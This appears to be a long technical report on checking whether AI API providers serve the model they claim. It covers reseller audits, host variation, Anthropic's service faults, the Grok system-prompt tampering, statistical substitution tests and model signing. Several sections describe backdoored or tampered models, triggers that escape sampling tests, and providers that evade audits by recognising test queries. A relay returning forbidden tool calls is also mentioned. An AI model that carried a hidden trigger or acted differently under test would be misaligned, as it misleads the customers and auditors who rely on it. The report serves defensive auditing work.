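If substitution caused all of the classifier's extra misses, the worst gateway would have sent about 87% of its GPT-5 requests to some other model (1 − 13.1/97.1). But a gateway that sent every request to GPT-5 might also score badly if it added its own instructions, because those could change the style that the classifier detects. Some gateways were indistinguishable from the official API, so reselling alone doesn't degrade a model.

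The same study tested for lost context in a 25-turn conversation. GPT-4o passed all 10 final memory checks through the official API, but only 3 of 10 through one gateway. The gateway could have used a weaker model or silently dropped the early messages. For GPT-4o, eight of the 10 gateways charged what their own token counts implied, and one charged 62.8% more.

These tests were each done once, on models that are no longer at the top of the market. Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays, and tested them again 11 to 18 days later. In the first round, seven of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price gave answers different enough from the official API's to be flagged, compared with two of the 10 that charged the official price or more. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the team didn't choose the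 relays at random.

The worst relay got 40.9% of the Opus 5 questions right in the first round, when the official API got 100%, and it did almost as badly in the second. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model that the team tested twice, nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 24.8 points behind in the second. In that round, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This would fit a relay that had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

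Input token counts also differed. For one question, the official API reported 36, and three relays reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be a long hidden system prompt or false accounting. All five relays that added more than 4,000 tokens to some requests also failed the answer comparison in both rounds, so hidden instructions plausibly caused at least some of the differences in answers. In an early pilot, removing one instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 out of 40.

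Wu and colleagues also looked for hostile edits, such as a lookalike package name or a hidden shell command in an answer about code, but confirmed none in 3,332 answers. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls that the request had forbidden. Of these, 24 came from one relay, and none appeared in the second round. An agent that executed such calls without checking them could take actions its owner had ruled out, whether or not anyone intended it.

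### The same open weights on different hosts

Every host of an open-weight model can download the same file, so differences in quality between hosts must come from what each host does with it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six open-weight models by sending requests through an aggregator and fixing which host answered. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% across 11 hosts on a short set of multi-step mathematics problems, but every host of every model scored 100% on a simple classification task.

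Larger tests of 100 to 150 questions confirmed that a fault can impair some abilities and spare others. One host's Llama 3.3 70B scored about as well as its competitors' on general knowledge but far worse on multi-step reasoning. Hosts often advertise how coarsely they have rounded the weights, but two that advertised the same rounding could still score very differently.

Paying more didn't reliably help. A study by He and colleagues found almost no correlation between price and accuracy (+0.05), although more expensive hosts were consistently faster. Price didn't predict the loss of accuracy in the CISPA audit either. The relays that Wu and colleagues tested are a partial exception, because most of the failures were at cheap ones.

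*Token Arena* (2026) found a narrower spread for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Across 19 services, its accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of about three problems. Speed varied twelvefold. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found that popular models cost about the same at most hosts but ran at very different speeds, and that hosts set different limits on how much text a model could take in.

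Much of this variation could have innocent causes. In a laboratory comparison, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on different inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, changing only the engine moved the score on school mathematics problems by 16.6 percentage points. That is nearly half the 35-point range across the Llama hosts, though the models and tests differed. A host could therefore download the right file, verify its hash and still serve noticeably worse answers than a competitor.

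Hosts also make deliberate choices that customers may not know about. *API-TAIL* classified 36 services running two popular open-weight models. Ten stored the weights in a coarse 4-bit format, documented their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's randomness setting. Even one model's developer appeared to penalize repetition on its own service.

### Three faults at Anthropic, and three more changes

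The faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 show how long a provider can take to notice a change in its own service. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September. The fix didn't reach every cloud platform until 18 September. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the two other bugs, which were easier to remove once engineers found them.

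In the worst hour, 16% of requests were affected, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some customers therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

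Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, which hid the damage. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. One bug came and went depending on what else the chip had just computed, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. A temporary fix from December 2024 had masked that bug until engineers removed the fix. Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September.

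A similar problem in spring 2026 came from outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

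The API wasn't affected, so a firm that sent its own requests to the same models would have seen no change, though its programmers might have if they used Claude Code. As in 2025, Anthropic's tests initially missed the problem.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

The closest thing to deliberate tampering in a live service happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that Grok used on X.

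The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) reported that an xAI employee had changed Grok to direct it towards a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", the company said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks. It had also blamed its staff in February, when somebody instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

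By xAI's account, one insider got past review and changed what a widely used AI system told the public, without changing its weights. xAI explained the change within two days, far faster than Anthropic explained its bugs, probably because Grok's replies were so bizarre. If the employee had made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products, users might not have noticed. Unlike weights, a system prompt is also readable text, so the offending line is easy to find and delete once somebody looks at it.

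Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI traced the behaviour to a code update on 7 July. The update had added an outdated instruction to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The May and July incidents looked much alike from outside, since Grok suddenly produced offensive political material in both. Only xAI's explanations distinguish the unauthorised act in May from the mistake in July. In a smaller failure in August 2026, Grok sent users gibberish because of a temporary bug, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026).

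### Telling an intruder from ordinary change

Ordinary changes are common, so a single change in a model's answers is poor evidence of an attack. Of the 21 combinations that passed the first test by Wu et al., two (about 10%) failed the second roughly two weeks later. When He et al. repeated their measurements after 13 days, the cheapest acceptable host had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because hosts became available again, limited their traffic or left the market.

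Suppose that in a given fortnight there is a 10% chance that the lender's relay changes noticeably without any intruder and, purely for illustration, a 1-in-10,000 chance that an intruder alters the weights in a way the lender could see. An intruder would be responsible for about one in 1,000 of the changes the lender noticed (0.0001 ÷ 0.1001). The lender should still investigate, since a bad answer does harm whatever caused it, but the cause would nearly always be a new setting, a cheaper model or a bug.

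The 3,332 clean answers from the relays do little to rule out a backdoor. If the answers were independent of each other, they put an upper limit of about 0.09% on the rate of injected content, but only for requests like those tested, which were harmless questions about code and software installation. A trigger that occurs in one request in a million would have only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,332 requests, and a trigger that the attacker invented might never occur by accident.

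For closed models, the reseller and gateway studies all treated the official API as correct, so their comparisons would not have revealed tampering at the provider itself. If an intruder had altered the weights of GPT-5 at OpenAI, an honest reseller would have passed on answers from the altered model, and those answers would have matched the official ones. With an open-weight model, a host serving tampered weights might stand out from its competitors, at least if the tampering lowered its scores.

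## How well outside tests detect a changed model

A firm that suspects its provider is serving a changed model can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and one mismatch is not evidence of a change. The firm has to test statistically whether the two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

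A test can raise a false alarm about an unchanged model or miss a changed one. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then measure the test's power, its chance of detecting a given change.

### Counting sevens

Suppose the firm asks for a random digit. The true model answers "7" 30% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 15% of the time. In 200 queries, the true model gives 60 sevens on average, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5. If the provider has swapped the model completely, the firm will see about 30 sevens, which is 4.6 standard errors below 60. The true model would give so few by chance less than once in a million tries.

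Now suppose the provider diverts only a tenth of the traffic. The share of sevens drops to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 28.5%, so 200 queries give about 57 sevens, and nobody could tell that from bad luck. The number of queries needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.015² ≈ 7,300

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for that false-alarm rate and that power, and 0.015 is the gap between 30% and 28.5%. The same formula gives about 73 queries for a complete swap. The gap is ten times smaller when the provider diverts a tenth of the traffic, and the firm needs a hundred times as many queries to see it.

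This also assumes that the firm knows the 30% figure exactly. If it has to estimate that figure by sending an equal number of queries to a reference copy, it needs roughly twice as many queries to each model.

### Comparing whole answers

A test that counts one digit ignores nearly everything a model writes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, expressed the customer's problem in statistical terms and built a test that uses the full text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference copy and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test compares the average similarity within each set of answers with the average similarity between the sets.

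In the digit example, suppose every answer is either 7 or 3, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the true model match 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), two from the substitute match 74.5% of the time, and one answer from each model match 64% of the time. The distance between the models is 0.58 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.64 = 0.045, whereas it would be zero if they were identical.

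Real samples never give a distance of exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. One way to find out is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the service.

Gao and colleagues ran the test with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, or 250 queries. Its median power was 77.4% against models with rounded weights or with watermarks (statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written). It detected every complete swap between model families but sometimes missed swaps within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for the closest pairs.

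The team then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that matched neither the full-precision weights nor the usual 16-bit version. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were unusually alike, so the cause could be either different weights or a setting that reduces randomness. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

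### One ordinary question at a time

A provider could notice an auditor who asks the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (ICLR 2026) describes a test that avoids this repetition by doing most of the work on the auditor's own machine.

The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user questions to the service once and to a local reference copy of the model 100 times. The local copy then scores all 101 answers to each question by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token falls, so an answer full of unexpected words scores high. The auditor ranks the service's answer among the local ones by score. If both models are the same, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, and about 10 of the 100 ranks should land in each tenth of the scale. If the service runs a different model, the ranks bunch up, and a standard statistical test measures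 how much.

To allow for partial substitution, the experiments averaged each test's power over every share of diverted requests from 0% to 100%. Against copies rounded to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues' test averaged 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 on the same models. Against 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, the rank test averaged 0.05, no better than its false-alarm rate. A hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to detect, at 0.86 to 0.90.

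A harmless formatting difference can mislead a test that compares text position by position. Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it 19% of the time without that correction.

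### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens along with the text. These probabilities can change even when the text does not, so they make small changes easier to detect. A firm would need about 16,000 queries to distinguish a 30% share of sevens from a 29% share by counting. If the API reports the probability, a handful of queries may be enough.

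The reported probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, because requests that a server processes together affect one another's rounding errors and successive requests may go to different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accounts for this variation. On each of two dates, it sends the single letter "x" ten times, asks for one token back each time and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the top candidates. It then averages the values for each token and shuffles the results between the two dates to test whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain.

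The team made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method gave an altered model a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test on the same models and 50% for random guessing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the services the team could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned these probabilities. A provider can also avoid the check by no longer returning them.

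Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get some of the same sensitivity from text alone by choosing the right prompts (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). In the lender's case, an applicant with 0.5 for both income and repayment record scores 0.50 and barely qualifies for the loan. Cutting the second weight from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers that score to 0.45, so the lender refuses the loan and this one application reveals the change.

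One method of detecting a changed model uses prompts for which an LLM's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a tied prompt it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. To find these prompts, the method sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as those of comparable text-only methods.

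Both methods compare a service with its own past behavior, so they need no reference copy of the model. They detect that something has changed, but the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a new batch of chips.

### Random numbers as a fingerprint

A firm may also want to check whether a service it has not monitored before is running the model it names. When asked to choose at random, models tend to favour certain answers, and these differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

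The full set has ten such tasks, including colours, cities and a coin flip, each in four languages. An auditor records how often each answer appears and compares the result with a fingerprint from a trusted deployment of the same model. With all 40 combinations, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. The error rate was 9.5% with about 240 one-token queries and 10.6% with about 120.

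Those error rates are good for a test that costs a few cents at most, but too high to justify an accusation. If 5 of 100 services were cheating, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about seven honest services and between four and five dishonest ones.

The figures also come from comparing two halves of the same collection of answers. The method was worse at separating genuine models from impostors when the fingerprint and the service came from different hosts of the same model. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the hosts differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some that firms most want to check, because the method needs the model's immediate reply.

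### Where the early tests failed

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the available methods against providers that try to avoid detection, and most did badly. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style could not distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, scoring about 50% on a two-way choice. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at best its family name, and a one-line system prompt could usually make it give a false one. Benchmarks hardly helped, because rounding the weights to 8 bits barely lowers the scores. An 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original, and did slightly better than the original on a set of hard science questions.

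Gao and colleagues' test also performed worse here than in their own paper. Against 8-bit versions of the smaller models, its power stayed below 20%. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, its power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The results differ partly because the earlier median of 77.4% also covered watermarks and coarser rounding, which are easier to detect.

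The simplest check is to switch off randomness and see whether a service and a local copy of the same model give identical answers. This check failed when Cai and colleagues tried it. Across 100 questions, they never found an exact match between a local copy and the services they tested, probably because of differences in hardware and software. They concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider. They considered token probabilities the strongest software evidence, but saw more promise in hardware that can prove which model it has loaded.

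False alarms caused by legitimate changes are also a serious problem for these tests. *AgentProv* tested five open-weight models, keeping the weights identical and changing only the system prompt. Gao and colleagues' test rejected three of the five after the addition of a system prompt that consisted of a single space. Across three different system prompts, that test raised a false alarm in 10 of 15 cases and the rank test in 8 of 15. Hosts often make such changes. In a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% reported token counts that didn't fit the model's official chat template.

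### What the newer tests improved

AgentProv's own test looks at which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and asks it to schedule a meeting. Models consistently choose some of these tools over others, and a system prompt rarely changes which ones. With 1,000 queries (20 such tasks, 50 tries each), the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. In the system-prompt experiment, it raised one false alarm in 15.

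The test is much weaker when the provider mixes models. It detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-4o, but not at 50%, so a provider could use a different model for half the requests and still pass.

*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies (October 2026), was built for partial substitution. It depends on a difference between two kinds of change. An honest host's settings make all the answers a little more or a little less surprising to the reference copy. A substitute that handles a tenth of the traffic produces a few answers that are very surprising and leaves the rest alone. The test works as follows:

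1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, once each, and uses a local copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is.
2. The auditor finds the one randomness setting that best fits the whole batch and corrects for it.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. The auditor flags the service if the count exceeds a limit set in advance, using answers that the local copy generated under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

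On 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The next table gives the detection rates for four substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary-length answers and 200 requests.

| What replaced Qwen3.8-27B | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
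| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows a gap in detection. The model is the same as in the row above, but when its developer serves it, Qwen3.8-27B doesn't assign unusually low probabilities to its long answers. Doubling the number of requests didn't improve detection.

API-TAIL's developers also ran the two older tests with limits loose enough to tolerate the same honest configurations. Neither test then detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. The developers adapted the older tests themselves, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to those tests, but AgentProv's false alarms also support this result.

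Counting sevens took 7,300 requests to reveal a 10% diversion, but 200 can be enough, depending on what the auditor counts. Both models often answer "7", so the substitute only shifts an average. Suppose instead that the true model never answers "0" and the substitute does so 15% of the time. With a tenth of the traffic diverted, zeros make up 1.5% of the answers, and the firm has an 80% chance of seeing at least one within 107 requests. Halving the diverted share doubles the number of requests needed when the substitute gives an answer the true model never gives, and quadruples it when the substitute only shifts an average.

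*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents a formal method for detecting when some requests are diverted to a different model. The method asks models for short random strings and looks for telltale answers among them. In one analysis of commercial models, separating honest from diluted service typically took about 8 queries when 40% of the traffic was diverted, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. IRIS, the version meant for actual audits, uses a more cautious rule. With 80 queries, it detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases.

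That average covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. It leaves out 54 pairs that were too alike, including close relatives, which are the most likely substitutes. IRIS can also estimate the diverted share, typically to within about four percentage points if the substitute is a known model. But when its developers compared hosts that all served the same open-weight model, it distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs of hosts, so a customer who treated every such difference as cheating would accuse many honest hosts.

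Cai and colleagues' conclusion about partial substitution is therefore out of date for many pairs of models, but it still largely holds for fine rounding of weights. API-TAIL isn't designed to flag 8-bit weights, which it counts as a legitimate configuration, and hosts with 4-bit weights passed its test on short answers.

### Providers that recognise the test

All of these results assume that the provider treats test queries like any other query. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that keeps a list of known benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Such a provider can pass any test built on those questions while answering nearly all queries with a changed model.

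Some tests are much easier to recognise than others. Hardly any real customer sends the letter "x" every hour or asks for eight random digits 80 times. The rank test and API-TAIL send ordinary user questions once each, which are far harder to pick out. However, the rank test's developers have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Bruckner argues that requests for random colours and numbers can be reworded endlessly, but leaves testing this to future work.

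A provider could also train the substitute to imitate the real model. AgentProv tested this by training a small Qwen model on a larger one's tool choices for 48 tasks. The imitation passed on those tasks but failed on 12 others that were not in its training data. An auditor can therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly. The lender can take such questions from its own loan applications, with names and other personal details changed, as long as it has a trusted copy of the model to compare the answers with.

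Bruckner argues more generally that a provider able to imitate the real model on every everyday prompt might as well run the real model, since the imitation would save little. This is persuasive for a provider that wants to save money, but it doesn't apply to someone who plants a backdoor, because they can run the real model with a small addition.

### Closed models have no independent copy

The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, so they work only for open-weight models. Gao and colleagues' test, the one-token fingerprints, AgentProv and IRIS need only answers from a source the auditor trusts. For GPT or Claude, that source is the maker's own API or a cloud platform that the maker supplies.

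This is good enough for checking a reseller, and the CISPA audit of resellers relied on it. AgentProv compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official API and found no differences. But, like the reseller audits, this comparison can't reveal a change to the model behind the official API.

A customer can partly get round this by using earlier results from the same service as the reference. The probability method and the borderline prompts both do so, and Gao and colleagues note that their test can too. The customer has to start before the tampering, because a baseline taken afterwards records the altered model as normal. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked probabilities hourly on 189 services for more than four months, they found, for instance, 11 likely changes at the host Chutes and 9 at Fireworks, or about 0.8 and 2.2 per service per year. Alarms at that rate are manageable, but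 the customer can't find out what caused them without asking the provider.

Comparing two routes to the same closed model, such as the maker's API and a cloud platform, would reveal tampering that affected only one of them, but not a change that the maker or someone else made before the maker delivered the model to the platform.

### Why backdoors escape

A test samples prompts, and it can only find differences that show up on the prompts it samples. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include at least one is

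1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

and a 95% chance would take about three million prompts.

Even a test that happened to include the trigger would probably miss the change. The tests in this section look for a pattern across many answers, so one wrongly approved loan among 9,999 normal answers would go unnoticed. API-TAIL, which comes closest to judging answers one by one, flagged a service only after finding more than five to eight strange answers in 200, with the threshold depending on the model and the length of the answers.

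Outside tests have one real chance of detecting a backdoor, because planting it may disturb the model's ordinary behaviour. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia passages had also changed detectably. If tracking probabilities can reveal one step of fine-tuning, it might reveal the training that put a backdoor into a service the customer was already monitoring, though the customer would learn only that the model had changed. Chauvin and colleagues name backdoors among the changes they would like to catch, but none of the altered models in their experiments contained one. Changes made with small adapters were the hardest to detect, both for their method and for the others they tried, and ProjectDiscovery used a small adapter to plant its backdoor for $8.

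Comparing a model's answers and probabilities on ordinary prompts cannot reveal all tampering. For example, Schulz and colleagues added a branch to a model's computation graph that leaves both unchanged unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

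## Hashes and signatures for model files

A provider that holds the model file can check it far more precisely than a customer can check the model's answers. Changing one weight changes the file's hash even if it never changes an answer, so a backdoor that no benchmark would reveal is as easy to detect as a ruined model. But the provider needs the correct hash to compare against, and model signing is a way to get it from the model's maker.

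### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually comes as a folder of files. Publishers split a large model's weights across several files, called shards. Hugging Face recommended shards of about 20 gigabytes in April 2025, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to sign such a folder in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. In its fullest form, the process has five steps:

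1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the tokenizer and the configuration.
2. The tool lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher records the signature in a public log. This step is optional.
5. Before loading the model, the host checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

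The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher can sign a model in any format without changing it. Hashing each file separately saves time because a computer can hash several at once. If a 140-gigabyte model is split into seven equal shards that each take 20 seconds to hash, hashing them in parallel takes 20 seconds instead of 140.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat warns that users could then combine files that don't belong together. Suppose version 1 of the lender's model weights income at 0.6 and repayment record at 0.4, version 2 weights both at 0.5, and each version keeps its two weights in separate shards. The applicant with an income of 0.5 and a repayment record of 0.6 scores 0.54 under version 1 and 0.55 under version 2. If somebody combines version 2's income weight with version 1's repayment weight, the score is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the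 lender refuses the loan, although both shards are validly signed. Signing the whole manifest prevents this, because neither version's manifest lists that combination.

### What fails when somebody changes the folder

Suppose the folder for version 1 holds four files: shard 1, which contains the weight 0.6; shard 2, which contains the weight 0.4; a tokenizer; and a configuration file. The table shows what the host would find after various changes.

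| Change to the folder | Result of the check |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 becomes 0.3 in shard 2 | The hash of shard 2 doesn't match; the other three do |
| One tokenizer entry turns "deny" into "allow" | The hash of the tokenizer doesn't match; both shards do |
| Somebody adds a Python file | All four hashes match, but the manifest doesn't list the fifth file |
| Somebody deletes the configuration file | The manifest lists a file that isn't there |
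| 0.4 becomes 0.3, and the attacker corrects the manifest | All the hashes match, but the signature on the manifest fails |
| The attacker also signs the new manifest | The signature is valid but belongs to somebody else |

Red Hat tested a signature-checking tool on one of IBM's Granite models. The tool accepted the complete model folder but reported a signature mismatch after Red Hat deleted the configuration file.

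The check in the last row of the table fails only if the host has specified whose signature it expects. A host that accepts any valid signature would load the attacker's model. The host should also specify which version it expects, because an old release's signature stays valid after the publisher replaces that release.

The check for extra files also has exceptions. By default, OpenSSF's signing tool skips files related to the version-control system Git, and IBM instructs Granite users to exclude two such items. Skipping these files is harmless as long as the software that loads the model never reads them.

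### Ten-minute certificates and a public log

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign tampered models until the publisher finds out and withdraws the key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, a developer or an automated training job first proves its identity by logging in. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model, and the signer can then discard the key.

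The signature and certificate go into a log that anyone can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from without detection. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. Removing an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that it contains a particular entry out of a million, the log supplies about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), which a verifier can use to recompute the final one.

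The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model in the company's name. The insider can still sign a model, so somebody at the company has to notice the log entry. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that implements the OpenSSF format, advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't expect.

The signing system can itself have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes one that could have turned a single stolen login token into permanent permission to sign. In Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepted, a signature consists of two values, R and S, and is valid if

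S·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key and h is a number that depends on the message. Sigstore failed to reject a public key equal to the curve's zero point. With that key, h·A is zero for every message, so one fixed signature is valid for all of them.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, and a verifier relies on a timestamp to show that the signer acted within that time. But the timestamp applies to the signature, which never changes in this attack, so one timestamp from those ten minutes could support forged signatures for years. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Hosts have to update their verification software to get them.

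### The manifest test on BadEngram

Fogel and colleagues built a verifier of this kind to detect their own attack, which hides a backdoor in a model's memory component. The publisher's signed manifest names an approved version of the model and lists a hash for every shard. It also lists any memory file that the publisher distributes separately and ties it to the matching version of the main network.

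In a test on the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the verifier accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. It identified exactly the six tensors (named blocks of weights) that the attack had changed, three of which contain only 10,240 weights each. A verifier that covered only the large look-up table would have missed the attack, because this version does not change the table.

A single trial is enough here because comparing hashes doesn't depend on the trigger or on how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. It would be weak evidence for one of the statistical tests of a model's answers. The trial shows that the procedure works on a model of this size and can locate the damage.

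Fogel and colleagues also list what their verifier can't catch. It would accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. It doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the signing system or the build pipeline, and it doesn't detect changes to the server's memory after the check.

Conversion is another weak point because a host that quantizes a model creates new files with new hashes, which the maker's signature doesn't cover. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends that anyone who fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model sign the result. If each new manifest also includes the hash of the model it came from, a host can follow the signatures back to the original maker, though it still has to trust everyone who altered the model along the way.

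The manifest also has to cover more than weights. A list of tensor hashes would miss ShadowLogic, which alters only the computation graph. HiddenLayer, the company behind ShadowLogic, helped develop the OpenSSF standard. The standard hashes whole files, so it covers the graph if the model file contains one. If the graph comes from the host's own software, the host has to verify that software separately.

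### A valid signature on a tampered product

A signed manifest doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the publisher signed it. The signing tool computes its hashes from the altered file, so the model passes every later hash and signature check. SolarWinds signed the infected Orion update after attackers had tampered with it.

The SolarWinds attackers didn't need a signing key, because they altered the build of the company's Orion software and SolarWinds then signed it. Even a certificate that expired after ten minutes would have made no difference. CoSAI, however, cites SolarWinds as a case in which leaked keys let attackers sign malicious software, and recommends short-lived certificates partly for that reason.

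The same paper more usefully recommends signing the file as early as possible, ideally when training finishes. If an insider then edited the file before publication, the signature would no longer match it. Early signing shortens the time when nobody can detect a change, but it can't protect the job that produces the file.

### Records of how the file came about

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. The best-known format, SLSA, lists the source code, its exact version and the automated job that built the file. For the lender's model, the record might show that a certain conversion script produced the served file from the master file, and give the hash of each. A host could refuse any file that lacks such a record or that came from an unfamiliar script.

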